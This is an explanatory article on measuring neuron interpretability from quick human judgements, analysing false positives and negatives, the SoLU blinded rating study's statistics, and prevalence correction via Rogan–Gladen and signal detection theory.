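# Measuring neuron interpretability with limited human effort: false positives and false negatives in quick judgements

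## What it means for a neuron to be interpretable, and how a judgement can be wrong

Interpretability research aims to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. The neuron is the smallest part that researchers commonly examine. They usually study one by collecting the inputs on which it responds most strongly and looking for what those inputs have in common. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2015 and 2016 that did this by hand in language networks and found neurons that track quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

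A modern network has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and few get more than a glance. Someone looks at a page of examples for a minute or two and records whether a plausible explanation comes to mind. These quick judgements can be false positives or false negatives. To say how often these errors occur, we first need to define a correct judgement, and researchers have done so in several ways.

### Neurons, activations and top examples

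A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer contains a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of that block. A neuron's output on a given token is a single number, its activation, and the paper counts the neuron as having fired whenever that number is positive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a stricter threshold, counting only a top fraction of a dataset's activations as firing, such as the highest 5 per cent. Neurons in image networks work in much the same way, with pictures as input.

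A hypothetical neuron in a small language model has an activation of 9.1 on "March" in "The lease ends on 4 March", 8.6 on "July" in "Born 17 July 1962", and zero on nearly everything else. To find the neuron's top examples, we run a large dataset through the model and take the snippets with the highest activations. If they all contain the name of a month, a natural explanation for the neuron is "names of months". An explanation here is a short statement of which inputs make the neuron fire.

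Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated triggers, whereas a monosemantic neuron has only one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They thought it was not detecting some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because images generated to excite it contained plainly recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, were slightly more cautious. They could not rule out a deep commonality, but found it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated things together. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. According to a forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model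 fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features (distinct properties of the input) than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions under which sharing works. Features must be sparse, meaning that few are present in any one input, so that two sharing a neuron seldom occur together. The network must also tolerate some interference when they do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports superposition in tiny networks, including one with clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shilov, Fel and colleagues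 (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, cite a rival proposal by Nick Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalisation across related patterns.

Superposition led many researchers to study sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to split a layer's activations into a larger set of directions, each ideally with one meaning. More recent work has strengthened the case for studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and that small sets of neurons carry out identifiable steps of reasoning, such as inferring a state from a city.

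### Three claims in one word

Calling the invented neuron interpretable might mean only that its strongest firings share a theme, which can be tested directly by looking at top examples. In a 2022 blinded rating study by Elhage and colleagues, evaluators marked a neuron interpretable if one rule or category covered at least 80 per cent of its strongest firings. Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper, saying that top examples show whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly, but that they had become pessimistic about how much this reveals about the rest of its range.

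A more demanding reading is that the neuron fires wherever the explanation applies and nowhere else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, call tests of this kind the observational mode. They check the neuron's activation on a set of strings that the explanation covers and on strings that it does not cover.

A neuron can fit a concept perfectly even if the network doesn't use it for that concept. For example, a neuron could carry information about years that no later layer uses. Huang and colleagues therefore add an intervention mode. They give the model a prompt that it completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is", and overwrite the neuron's activation with the value it had when the prompt named a different year. If the model uses the neuron for the year, its answer should change to match the other prompt. Barez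 and colleagues also require this kind of causal effect. In their account, a neuron corresponds to "blue" if it fires on the word, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when someone manipulates it.

Removing a neuron to test whether a model uses it can also wrongly suggest that the neuron plays no part in a behaviour. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that together make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off the other neurons in the same six layers, apart from a few that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and measured how far the model's predictions moved, where zero means no change. The predictions moved by 0.06 with all six neurons kept and by 4.56 with none of them kept. Keeping just one of the six reduced the change to 0.68, so that neuron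 contributes much of the effect. Yet removing it while keeping the other five made almost no difference, because the others compensated for its absence.

Each of the three claims can be true of a neuron when another is false. A neuron's top examples can share a theme that fits its other activations poorly. An explanation can fit well even though the neuron has no effect on the output, and a neuron that does affect the output may show no theme in its inputs. A quick judgement is evidence about the first claim, that the top examples share a theme. Most disputes about such judgements concern how far they also support the claim that the explanation fits everywhere.

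### Wrong about the neuron, wrong about the inputs

Elhage and colleagues named the two ways a quick judgement about a neuron can be wrong. In a false positive, the neuron seems to have a plausible explanation that would turn out wrong on closer inspection. In a false negative, the neuron has a simple, correct explanation that the evaluator does not find in time. False negatives lower the judgement's sensitivity, which is the share of truly interpretable neurons it classifies correctly, and false positives lower its specificity, which is the share of truly uninterpretable neurons it classifies correctly.

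An explanation can also be too broad, covering inputs on which the neuron does not fire, or too narrow, missing inputs on which it does. Here are ten snippets for the invented neuron, each with its highest token activation. The neuron counts as firing on a snippet if that activation is above zero.

| Snippet | Activation | Fires | Matches "names of months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lease ends on 4 March | 9.1 | yes | yes |
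| Born 17 July 1962 | 8.6 | yes | yes |
| Closed from 12 October | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| Rent is due by 1 June | 7.2 | yes | yes |
| Invoice dated 14/03/2021 | 1.4 | yes | no |
| August is hot here | 0 | no | yes |
| We married in September | 0 | no | yes |
| A cold January morning | 0 | no | yes |
| She bought three apples | 0 | no | no |
| The engine failed twice | 0 | no | no |

The precision of an explanation is the share of matching inputs on which the neuron fires. Seven snippets match "names of months" and the neuron fires on four of them, so precision is 4/7, or 0.57. Recall is the share of firing inputs that match. The neuron fires on five snippets, four of which match, so recall is 4/5, or 0.80. The explanation is too broad because it includes months without a day, and slightly too narrow because it misses the date written in figures. "Dates in July" would have a precision of 1 and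 a recall of 0.20, while "anything to do with the calendar" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 5/8. "Dates that include the day" scores 1 on both.

Suppose an evaluator sees only the four strongest firings. All four contain a month, so nothing counts against the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this is a general weakness, because asking people whether top examples fit an explanation measures only recall. Their example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, and only precision separates them, at 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet". Precision alone can't separate "pet" from "dog", which misses the cat but also scores 1.

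Real explanations can fail in both ways at once. Huang and colleagues examined a neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, whose explanation was "days of the week". The neuron fired on a sentence about a Wednesday music class but not on "Thursday" in another sentence, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Papers sometimes swap the terms precision and recall. The usage above follows Huang and colleagues, with the explanation as the predictor and the neuron's firing as the fact to predict. Other authors treat the neuron as a detector and the concept as the fact to detect, which swaps the two measures. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), for example, low precision with high recall suggests that a neuron is polysemantic or represents something more general than the concept under test. With the explanation as predictor, the same neuron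 has high precision and low recall. From here on, the explanation is always the predictor.

The two levels of error do not always match. An evaluator who marks the invented neuron interpretable because of "names of months" has an explanation that fails on closer study, so the verdict is a false positive as Elhage and colleagues define it. But a simple correct explanation exists. Someone who only wants to count interpretable neurons might say that the evaluator was right for the wrong reason, while someone who planned to use this neuron to find every mention of a month would be badly misled. Few explanations of real neurons will reach 1 on both measures, and there is no natural cut-off below which an explanation counts as wrong, so each study has to choose one.

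### Where the errors come from

False positives have four main causes. First, the evaluator may see no counterexamples, which are inputs that fit the suspected pattern but don't make the neuron fire. Elhage and colleagues displayed these only when they happened to be in the same snippet as a firing. Second, top examples leave out weak firings, which may follow a different rule, as happens on a small scale with the date in figures above. Third, the dataset may be narrow. In a collection of leases, for example, a neuron for dates in general looks like a neuron for rent deadlines. Fourth, people readily see patterns, even in snippets that resemble each other by chance.

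False negatives have other sources. A minute or two may be too short to recognise an abstract or intricate concept. The concept may also be unfamiliar. Some InceptionV1 neurons at first confused Olah and colleagues, but turned out to respond to coarse patterns on one side of a patch and fine patterns on the other, a useful cue to the edge of an object against a blurred background. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural human description, and it is debatable whether missing one is an error. A neuron's role may also show only in its outputs. Shilov and colleagues found a pair of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the word "fraction" less likely, and the texts on which such neurons fire need not share a topic.

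### Why researchers settle for a quick look

More careful investigation would remove many of these errors, and researchers have done this for a few neurons. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves, and Elhage and colleagues note that fully investigating those few neurons took two papers.

Nobody can do the same for a whole model. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons by Feldhus and Kopf's count, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives 239,616 for Gemma-2-2B. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. One person spending two minutes on each of Llama's neurons would need more than 15,000 hours, which is over seven years of forty-hour weeks. Inspecting sparse autoencoder features could take even longer. Researchers extracted roughly 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral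 Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), and two minutes on each would take more than a million hours. Anyone who wants a figure for a whole network by human inspection therefore has to draw a sample, and the longer each neuron takes, the smaller that sample will be.

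## The blinded rating study of 660 neurons

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied whether a change to a model's design makes its neurons easier to interpret. They sampled neurons from eleven language models and spent a minute or two on each. They acknowledged that working this quickly would produce both false positives and false negatives, but accepted these errors so that they could cover many neurons.

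### The models under comparison

Each neuron turns the sum of its inputs into an output using a fixed formula called its activation function. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual function with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), in which neurons with large inputs suppress the outputs of other neurons in the same layer. For example, inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 give outputs of roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. The researchers hoped this would lead a model to represent each concept with its own neuron, because a concept spread thinly over many neurons would produce much weaker outputs.

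On its own, SoLU made a model perform like a standard one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a layer norm, which rescales all of a layer's outputs together, restored the performance. The final SoLU models predicted text about as well as their baselines, with any difference no larger than the effect of changing model size by 5 per cent. Worse performance therefore can't explain a difference in interpretability between the two. The extra layer norm could, though, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a 16-layer control model that had the layer norm without SoLU.

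### Three to six seconds per snippet

Three of the authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the neurons. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long and containing tokens on which the neuron fired heavily. These tokens were shaded red, with different shades for different activations. The rater had one to two minutes per neuron, or three to six seconds per snippet, which is enough time to skim the coloured words but not to read the paragraphs around them.

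The rater then applied the 80 per cent threshold by checking whether one rule covered at least that share of the neuron's strongest firings. The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as example rules. If each of 20 snippets contains one strong firing, at least 16 must fit the rule. A neuron that fires on apples in 17 snippets and on tax law in the other three would pass, even though it is polysemantic in its top examples.

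The raters judged 60 randomly chosen neurons from the baseline model and 60 from the SoLU model at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), plus 60 from the control, for a total of 660. At one to two minutes per neuron, one pass through them takes 11 to 22 hours, or roughly four to seven hours per person if the three raters shared them equally. If all three judged every neuron, the total was 33 to 66 hours.

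The raters saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from. Blinding was important because they had designed one of the two models and had an interest in its doing well. However, a rater who had spent months with both kinds of model might still have recognised SoLU neurons from the pattern of shading, because SoLU concentrates activation on the strongest neurons. Asking the raters to guess each neuron's source would have tested this, but Elhage and colleagues report no such check.

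### The results and their sampling error

In the four models with up to 40 layers, the raters marked about 35 per cent of baseline neurons and about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons as interpretable. At 64 layers, the shares were 33 and 42 per cent. The control model's share was about halfway between those of the baseline and SoLU.

Sixty neurons are a tiny part of any of these models except perhaps the smallest, so some of each difference could be due to chance in which neurons were sampled. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for tests of language models, which also apply to neurons. If a share *p* of *n* neurons passes, the standard error, or typical distance between the sample's share and the true one, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 60 neurons, this is 6.2 percentage points at a share of 35 per cent and 6.3 at 60 per cent. The standard error of the gap between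 two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(6.2² + 6.3²), or 8.8 points. By convention, a gap of about two standard errors or more is considered unlikely to be due to chance.

| Neurons compared | Per model | Baseline | SoLU | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One size, up to 40 layers | 60 | 35% | 60% | 25 points | 8.8 points | 2.8 |
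| Those four sizes pooled | 240 | 35% | 60% | 25 points | 4.4 points | 5.7 |
| 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 42% | 9 points | 8.8 points | 1.0 |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap across the four smaller sizes together. The 95 per cent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side of the gap) runs from 16 to 34 points. Pooling only the sizes at which SoLU did well overstates its advantage a little, but adding the 64-layer neurons still leaves a gap of about 22 points, or 5.5 standard errors. Elhage and colleagues published no standard errors for the result. They argued from the sample size and the consistency of the gap across models, and these calculations support their argument.

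The result for the control is less conclusive. A model halfway between 35 and 60 per cent lies 12.5 points from each, which is about 1.4 standard errors with 60 neurons in each group. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layer norm may provide some of the benefit but not all of it. That is a reasonable guess, but the ratings would also be unsurprising if the layer norm provided none of the benefit or all of it.

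These calculations treat every neuron as an independent draw with one verdict. They use rounded shares and apply the same 35 and 60 per cent to all four smaller sizes, which the published description supports only approximately. They account only for chance in the choice of neurons. Each comparison involves one trained model of each kind, which leaves unknown how much the share would change if someone trained the same model again.

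### How the raters shared the work

Elhage and colleagues do not fully explain how they divided the neurons among the three raters, and the division affects the standard errors. If all three judged the same 60 neurons, there would be 180 verdicts. Treating these as verdicts on 180 separate neurons would give a standard error of 3.6 points for the baseline instead of 6.2, which would be too low because raters tend to agree about the same neuron. If the three verdicts on a neuron always agreed, they would count as one. For grouped data, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation within each group. On one reading-comprehension test with groups of questions about shared passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

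The division of neurons among raters also matters if each neuron was rated by only one person. Because the order was random, each person probably saw similar numbers of baseline and SoLU neurons at a given size, so a strict rater would lower both shares and barely affect the comparison. Comparisons between sizes lack this protection. If a stricter person judged more of the 64-layer neurons, that model would look worse for reasons unrelated to its neurons.

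Later studies of sparse autoencoder features were more explicit. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 features from the model Pythia-2.8B. Each rater judged one feature from a standard autoencoder and one from the new design at every location studied in the model, so that each person's strictness affected both designs equally. The raters could also answer "maybe". *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes a similar blinded study, also with five raters and three possible answers, and gives a confidence interval for the share of each answer.

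### One rater with a higher bar

The three raters disagreed about the baseline models. Two found about 40 per cent of baseline neurons interpretable and the third about 20 per cent, while all three found about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons interpretable. The published baseline figure of 35 per cent is close to the raters' average of 33, so it does not show the twofold difference between raters who followed the same written instructions.

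The third rater's results are unlikely to come from simply having drawn worse neurons. If the three raters split the 240 baseline neurons from the smaller models equally, each judged 80, and the 20-point difference between this rater and the other two is 3.4 standard errors. If they all judged the same neurons, chance differences between samples can't explain it at all. After unblinding the data and discussing it, Elhage and colleagues came to think that this rater had a stricter standard and in particular was less willing to ignore small activations. They suggested that SoLU's advantage might be larger under a stricter definition, but hesitated to draw a strong inference.

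A stricter standard would ordinarily lower the share of neurons rated interpretable in both models, but here it halved the baseline's share and left SoLU's unchanged. The likely reason is that SoLU shrinks small activations. The raters saw activations from before the extra layer norm, so a SoLU neuron would have shown fewer faint, off-topic firings for a strict rater to count as evidence of other meanings. Those weak signals remain in the model. According to Barez and colleagues, the suppressed neurons stay polysemantic and the layer norm can amplify them again. Some of the strict rater's 40-point gap between the models may therefore reflect which activations were visible to the raters rather than how many meanings the neurons had.

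The disagreement between raters also limits what the absolute percentages can show. For the pooled baseline neurons, the standard error from sampling is 3.1 percentage points, while changing the rater moves the figure by 20 points. Sampling more neurons would reduce only the sampling error. The strict rater presumably made fewer false positives and more false negatives than the others, but nobody verified any of the disputed neurons in depth, so the study doesn't show which rating standard is better. Elhage and colleagues also don't report how often two raters reached the same verdict on the same neuron.

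### Why did the 64-layer model do worse?

SoLU's measured advantage was smaller in the largest model, which has about 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The rates of 33 per cent for the baseline and 42 per cent for SoLU correspond to about 20 and 25 of the 60 neurons rated from each version, a difference of five neurons. The confidence interval for the gap runs from 8 points in the baseline's favour to 26 in SoLU's, so it includes both no benefit and the 25-point gap seen in the smaller models.

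There are too few ratings to establish either the sharp transition that Elhage and colleagues described at around this size or their claim that the gain remains above zero. SoLU's advantage shrank by 16 points between the smaller models and the largest, but the standard error is 9.8 points, so the change is only 1.6 standard errors. SoLU's own share fell from 60 to 42 per cent, a change of 2.5 standard errors, which is better evidence that something changed. However, that comparison is between model sizes, so it depends on who rated which neurons.

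Elhage and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the fall, if it is real. One is that larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a person is less likely to recognise in a minute or two. The neurons would then still be interpretable, and the fall would come from false negatives. Their impression was that the 64-layer neurons did represent more sophisticated concepts. The other explanation is that something about deep models, or about how they train, weakens SoLU's effect, in which case the neurons really are less interpretable than those in the smaller SoLU models.

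Some outside evidence supports the first reading. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters who had inspected features by a similar method thought they had probably missed some of the more abstract ones. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation for each neuron and then scored how well it accounted for the neuron's activations. The method worked poorly for larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the same work, describes the scores as plummeting. A low score, like a rater's "no", could mean either that the neuron has no simple explanation or that the explainer missed it. But OpenAI's scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and people still wrote better ones than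 GPT-4, so at least part of the shortfall was due to the explainer.

The baseline neurons complicate this reading. If concepts grow harder to recognise as models grow, the baseline share should have fallen too, but it only went from 35 to 33 per cent. The few baseline neurons that pass might be the ones with simple triggers, such as a single word, and models of any size may have some of these. Or the sample may be too small to show a fall. The interval for the change runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 11, so the study could have missed a sizeable fall.

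Elhage and colleagues mention a possible mechanism for the second reading elsewhere in the paper. They split their larger models across several chips and, to avoid extra communication between chips, let neurons compete only within blocks rather than across the whole layer. In informal experiments this made no substantial difference to interpretability, so it is at most a possible explanation.

Examining the rejected neurons for longer would have separated the two readings with fairly little effort. For the SoLU share at 64 layers to match the 60 per cent of the smaller models, 11 of the 35 neurons that the raters rejected would need to have simple explanations that they missed. Spending half an hour on each of the 35 would take about 17 hours. Settling whether SoLU helps at all at this size would require a larger sample. Miller recommends working out the sample size in advance with a power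 analysis, which calculates how large an effect a study could reliably detect. With 60 neurons per model, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of about 25 percentage points. Detecting a 9-point gap with the same reliability would take about 450 neurons from each model, or 15 to 30 hours of rating.

### The case for measuring something so modest

Elhage and colleagues thought the quick verdicts were useful for two reasons, though they did not claim to have counted interpretable neurons. They expected the verdicts to correlate with whether neurons are interpretable on closer study. They also thought ease of interpretation is valuable in itself, because anyone trying to reverse-engineer a large group of neurons is more likely to succeed if most of them take little effort to understand.

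The first argument is plausible, but the study contains no data on how strong the correlation is, which would have required following up at least some of the 660 neurons. The correlation does not need to be strong to rank two models, provided the raters err at about the same rates on both. An activation function that changes what weak firings look like could make those rates differ. Elhage and colleagues saw signs of trouble when they informally examined a neuron for the words "left" and "right", and they later lost confidence in the measure as a guide to designing models.

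The second argument depends on the quick explanations being mostly right. If a rater decides within a minute that a neuron detects music when it actually detects only song titles, the neuron was easy to interpret, but the interpretation doesn't help anyone build a larger explanation from it. Ease of interpretation is useful only if the rate of false positives is reasonably low, so the two arguments are less independent than they look.

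The broader finding, that a model's design affects how easily people or programs can explain its neurons, has held up better than SoLU has. OpenAI also found that training models with different activation functions raised its automated scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that lets only its strongest activations through. Explanations for 100 of its neurons scored an average of 0.866 on an automated test, 43 per cent higher than for a standard model that predicts text equally well. Researchers on the same project inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or loud noises. That result isn't conclusive, because a model in which only 86 per cent of neurons pass would produce it about one time in twenty.

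The Anthropic group gave up on designing monosemantic models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues report that individual neurons had several meanings even when only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition. They illustrate why with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each predicting a different next token. The model's average prediction error (its loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

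### The missing counterexamples

Elhage and colleagues singled out the shortage of counterexamples as the protocol's weakness. Raters saw a counterexample only when it happened to share a snippet with a firing, and how often that happened must have depended on the pattern. A few paragraphs of English contain dozens of commas, so a rater who wrongly suspected a comma neuron would have seen plenty of unshaded commas. A rater who suspected a neuron for the names of rivers might have seen one river per snippet, always shaded because the snippet had been chosen for that firing. False positives of this kind should therefore be most common for rare and specific triggers, where a theme running through 20 snippets also looks most convincing.

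Looking for counterexamples afterwards requires knowing what rule each rater had in mind. Under the 2022 instructions, raters only had to give a verdict. The raters in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* also typed their explanation whenever they had one, which takes a few more seconds per feature and lets other people test it.

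## Estimating the true share of interpretable neurons from quick verdicts

If raters mark 35 per cent of a sample of neurons as interpretable, some of those neurons are false positives and some of the other 65 per cent are false negatives. The true share differs from 35 per cent unless the two kinds of error cancel out. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use a cheap test to estimate how common a disease is. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and explains how to adjust it.

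The adjustment works for neurons if we treat the quick judgement as the screening test and deep verification as the definitive diagnosis. A neuron then counts as truly interpretable if it would pass deep verification at the researchers' chosen cut-off for a good explanation.

### From the apparent share to the true share

Suppose 250 of a model's 1,000 neurons are truly interpretable, and the raters' sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. These numbers are invented, because Elhage and colleagues did not measure their raters' error rates. The raters correctly mark 200 of the 250 interpretable neurons as interpretable, and wrongly mark 150 of the other 750 as interpretable. They therefore mark 350 neurons, or 35 per cent, as interpretable, when the true share is 25 per cent.

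In general, let π be the true share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The apparent share *p* is the sum of the correct and the mistaken positives:

*p* = *Se* × π + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With both rates at 0.8, an apparent share of 35 per cent implies a true share of 0.15/0.6, or 25 per cent, and an apparent share of 60 per cent implies 0.40/0.6, or 67 per cent. If the raters in the blinded study were this accurate on both kinds of model, their 25-point gap between baseline and SoLU neurons would imply a true gap of 42 points.

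The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. When two models share the same error rates, the apparent gap between them is the true gap multiplied by *J*, so equal errors shrink a real difference but cannot create or reverse one. Dividing by *J* also magnifies sampling error, so the baseline's standard error of 6.2 points for 60 neurons grows to about 10 points, even if we know the error rates exactly.

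The corrected shares depend heavily on which error rates we assume:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True share if 35% appear interpretable | True share if 60% appear interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 31% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 8% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 50% | 100% |

Some assumed values of sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*) give impossible answers. The software guide *single test*, from the Bristol Vaccine Centre, warns that the formula breaks down when the apparent share lies outside the range from 1 − *Sp* to *Se*. If we ignore sampling error, raters who do better than chance can therefore pass 60 per cent of a model's neurons only if their sensitivity on that model is at least 0.60, and as few as 35 per cent only if their specificity is at least 0.65.

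The formula also shows that the reliability of a verdict on a single neuron depends on the model's true share of interpretable neurons, even when the raters' skill stays the same. In the first invented model, 200 of the 350 positive verdicts are right, or 57 per cent. In a model where 67 per cent of neurons are truly interpretable, 89 per cent of the same raters' positive verdicts are right. Negative verdicts become less reliable as the true share rises, with 8 per cent wrong in the first model and 33 per cent in the second.

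### Blinding does not equalise error rates

Now suppose both models have a true share of 25 per cent and sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but specificity is 0.8 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The first model's apparent share is still 35 per cent. The second's is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 58 per cent. The raters would report a 23-point improvement even though the true shares are equal.

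Blinding would not prevent this, because even an impartial rater will pass more of one model's uninterpretable neurons if they look cleaner than the other's. Swets, Getty and colleagues (1991) described a related problem in medicine, where case difficulty can affect the measured accuracy of two diagnostic methods differently and so distort a comparison between them.

SoLU could plausibly have this effect because it shrinks the weak firings that might have alerted a rater to a second meaning. Elhage and colleagues were later pessimistic about top examples, "at least once one begins trying to optimize for large activations to be monosemantic". A design change that makes only the strong firings more monosemantic would lower the specificity of judgements based on them.

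If the true share were 25 per cent in both models and sensitivity stayed at 0.8, specificity would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.47 to produce the entire gap between 35 and 60 per cent. Raters would have to pass more than half of the uninterpretable SoLU neurons. That is a large drop, so some of the gain is probably real if interpretability refers only to strong firings. The gain is less certain if an explanation must fit the neuron's whole range, because the raters saw little evidence about weaker firings.

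Unequal error rates can even reverse a comparison. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grader is an imperfect test, like a human rater. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, on which Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. One grader had a *J* of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval far from zero.

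Using separate error rates for each model avoided giving a wrong answer with high confidence, but the interval for the difference between the models ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference between them and its confidence interval. For neurons, that would mean verifying some from every model, because error rates measured on one model may not apply to another.

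### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

Raters can reduce false positives by becoming stricter, but they will then reject more neurons that are truly interpretable. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perceptual decisions, describes this trade-off. In this theory, the rater forms an impression of how coherent each neuron is. Interpretable neurons seem more coherent than uninterpretable ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The rater judges a neuron interpretable if its apparent coherence exceeds a threshold.

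In the simplest version, both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and *d′* is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the formula *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the rate of correct positives, *F* is the rate of false alarms and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. For neurons, *H* is the sensitivity and *F* is one minus the specificity. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, *d′* is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68.

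The table applies this model to invented raters judging a set of neurons, 25 per cent of which are truly interpretable. The first three rows differ only in the threshold.

| Rater | *d′* | Sensitivity | Specificity | Apparent share | Positive verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.68 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 48% | 47% |
| Middling | 1.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 35% | 57% |
| Strict | 1.68 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 24% | 69% |
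| Middling, with better evidence | 2.56 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 30% | 75% |

Three equally skilled raters would thus report that between 24 and 48 per cent of the same neurons are interpretable. The strict rater's figure is almost exactly right, but only because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. About three in ten of that rater's positive verdicts are still wrong. Only the last rater makes fewer errors of both kinds than the middling one, which takes more time, more skill or more informative examples.

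The blinded study's 80 per cent cutoff is a threshold of this kind. For example, a single rule might cover 90 per cent of one neuron's strong firings and 70 per cent of another's, so only the first neuron should pass. Each is judged on 20 strong firings drawn at random from a larger set. If at least 16 of the 20 firings must fit the rule, the first neuron passes 96 per cent of the time and the second 24 per cent. Raising the requirement to 18 cuts the second neuron's chance to 4 per cent, but the first then passes only 68 per cent of the time.

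Showing 40 firings and keeping the bar at 80 per cent reduces both errors. The first neuron then passes 98 per cent of the time and the second 11 per cent. But more strong firings cannot show whether the rule holds for weak ones or has counterexamples.

The written rule also leaves raters to decide how broad a category can be before it stops counting as one rule, and how weak a firing they can ignore. The stricter rater in the blinded study appears to have differed from the others mainly on how weak a firing to ignore.

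### Which error costs more

*The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (Swets, 1992) treats the threshold as a choice that depends on the situation and purpose. If a false positive carries a loss of *C*₁ and a false negative a loss of *C*₂, accepting a neuron when the probability that it is interpretable exceeds *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂) gives the lowest expected loss. The cut-off is 50 per cent when the two losses are equal and 90 per cent when the loss from a false positive is nine times as large.

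Researchers who screen neurons for in-depth study lose time verifying each false positive, and they may never look at a false negative again. Out of 1,000 neurons, 250 of them interpretable, the lenient rater in the table would send 483 for verification and find 225 of the interpretable ones. The strict rater would send 239 and find 164. Being lenient therefore finds 61 more interpretable neurons but takes 244 more verifications, or four for each extra neuron found. That might be worthwhile for someone trying to find every neuron involved in a dangerous behaviour, but not for someone who needs a dozen clear examples for a demonstration.

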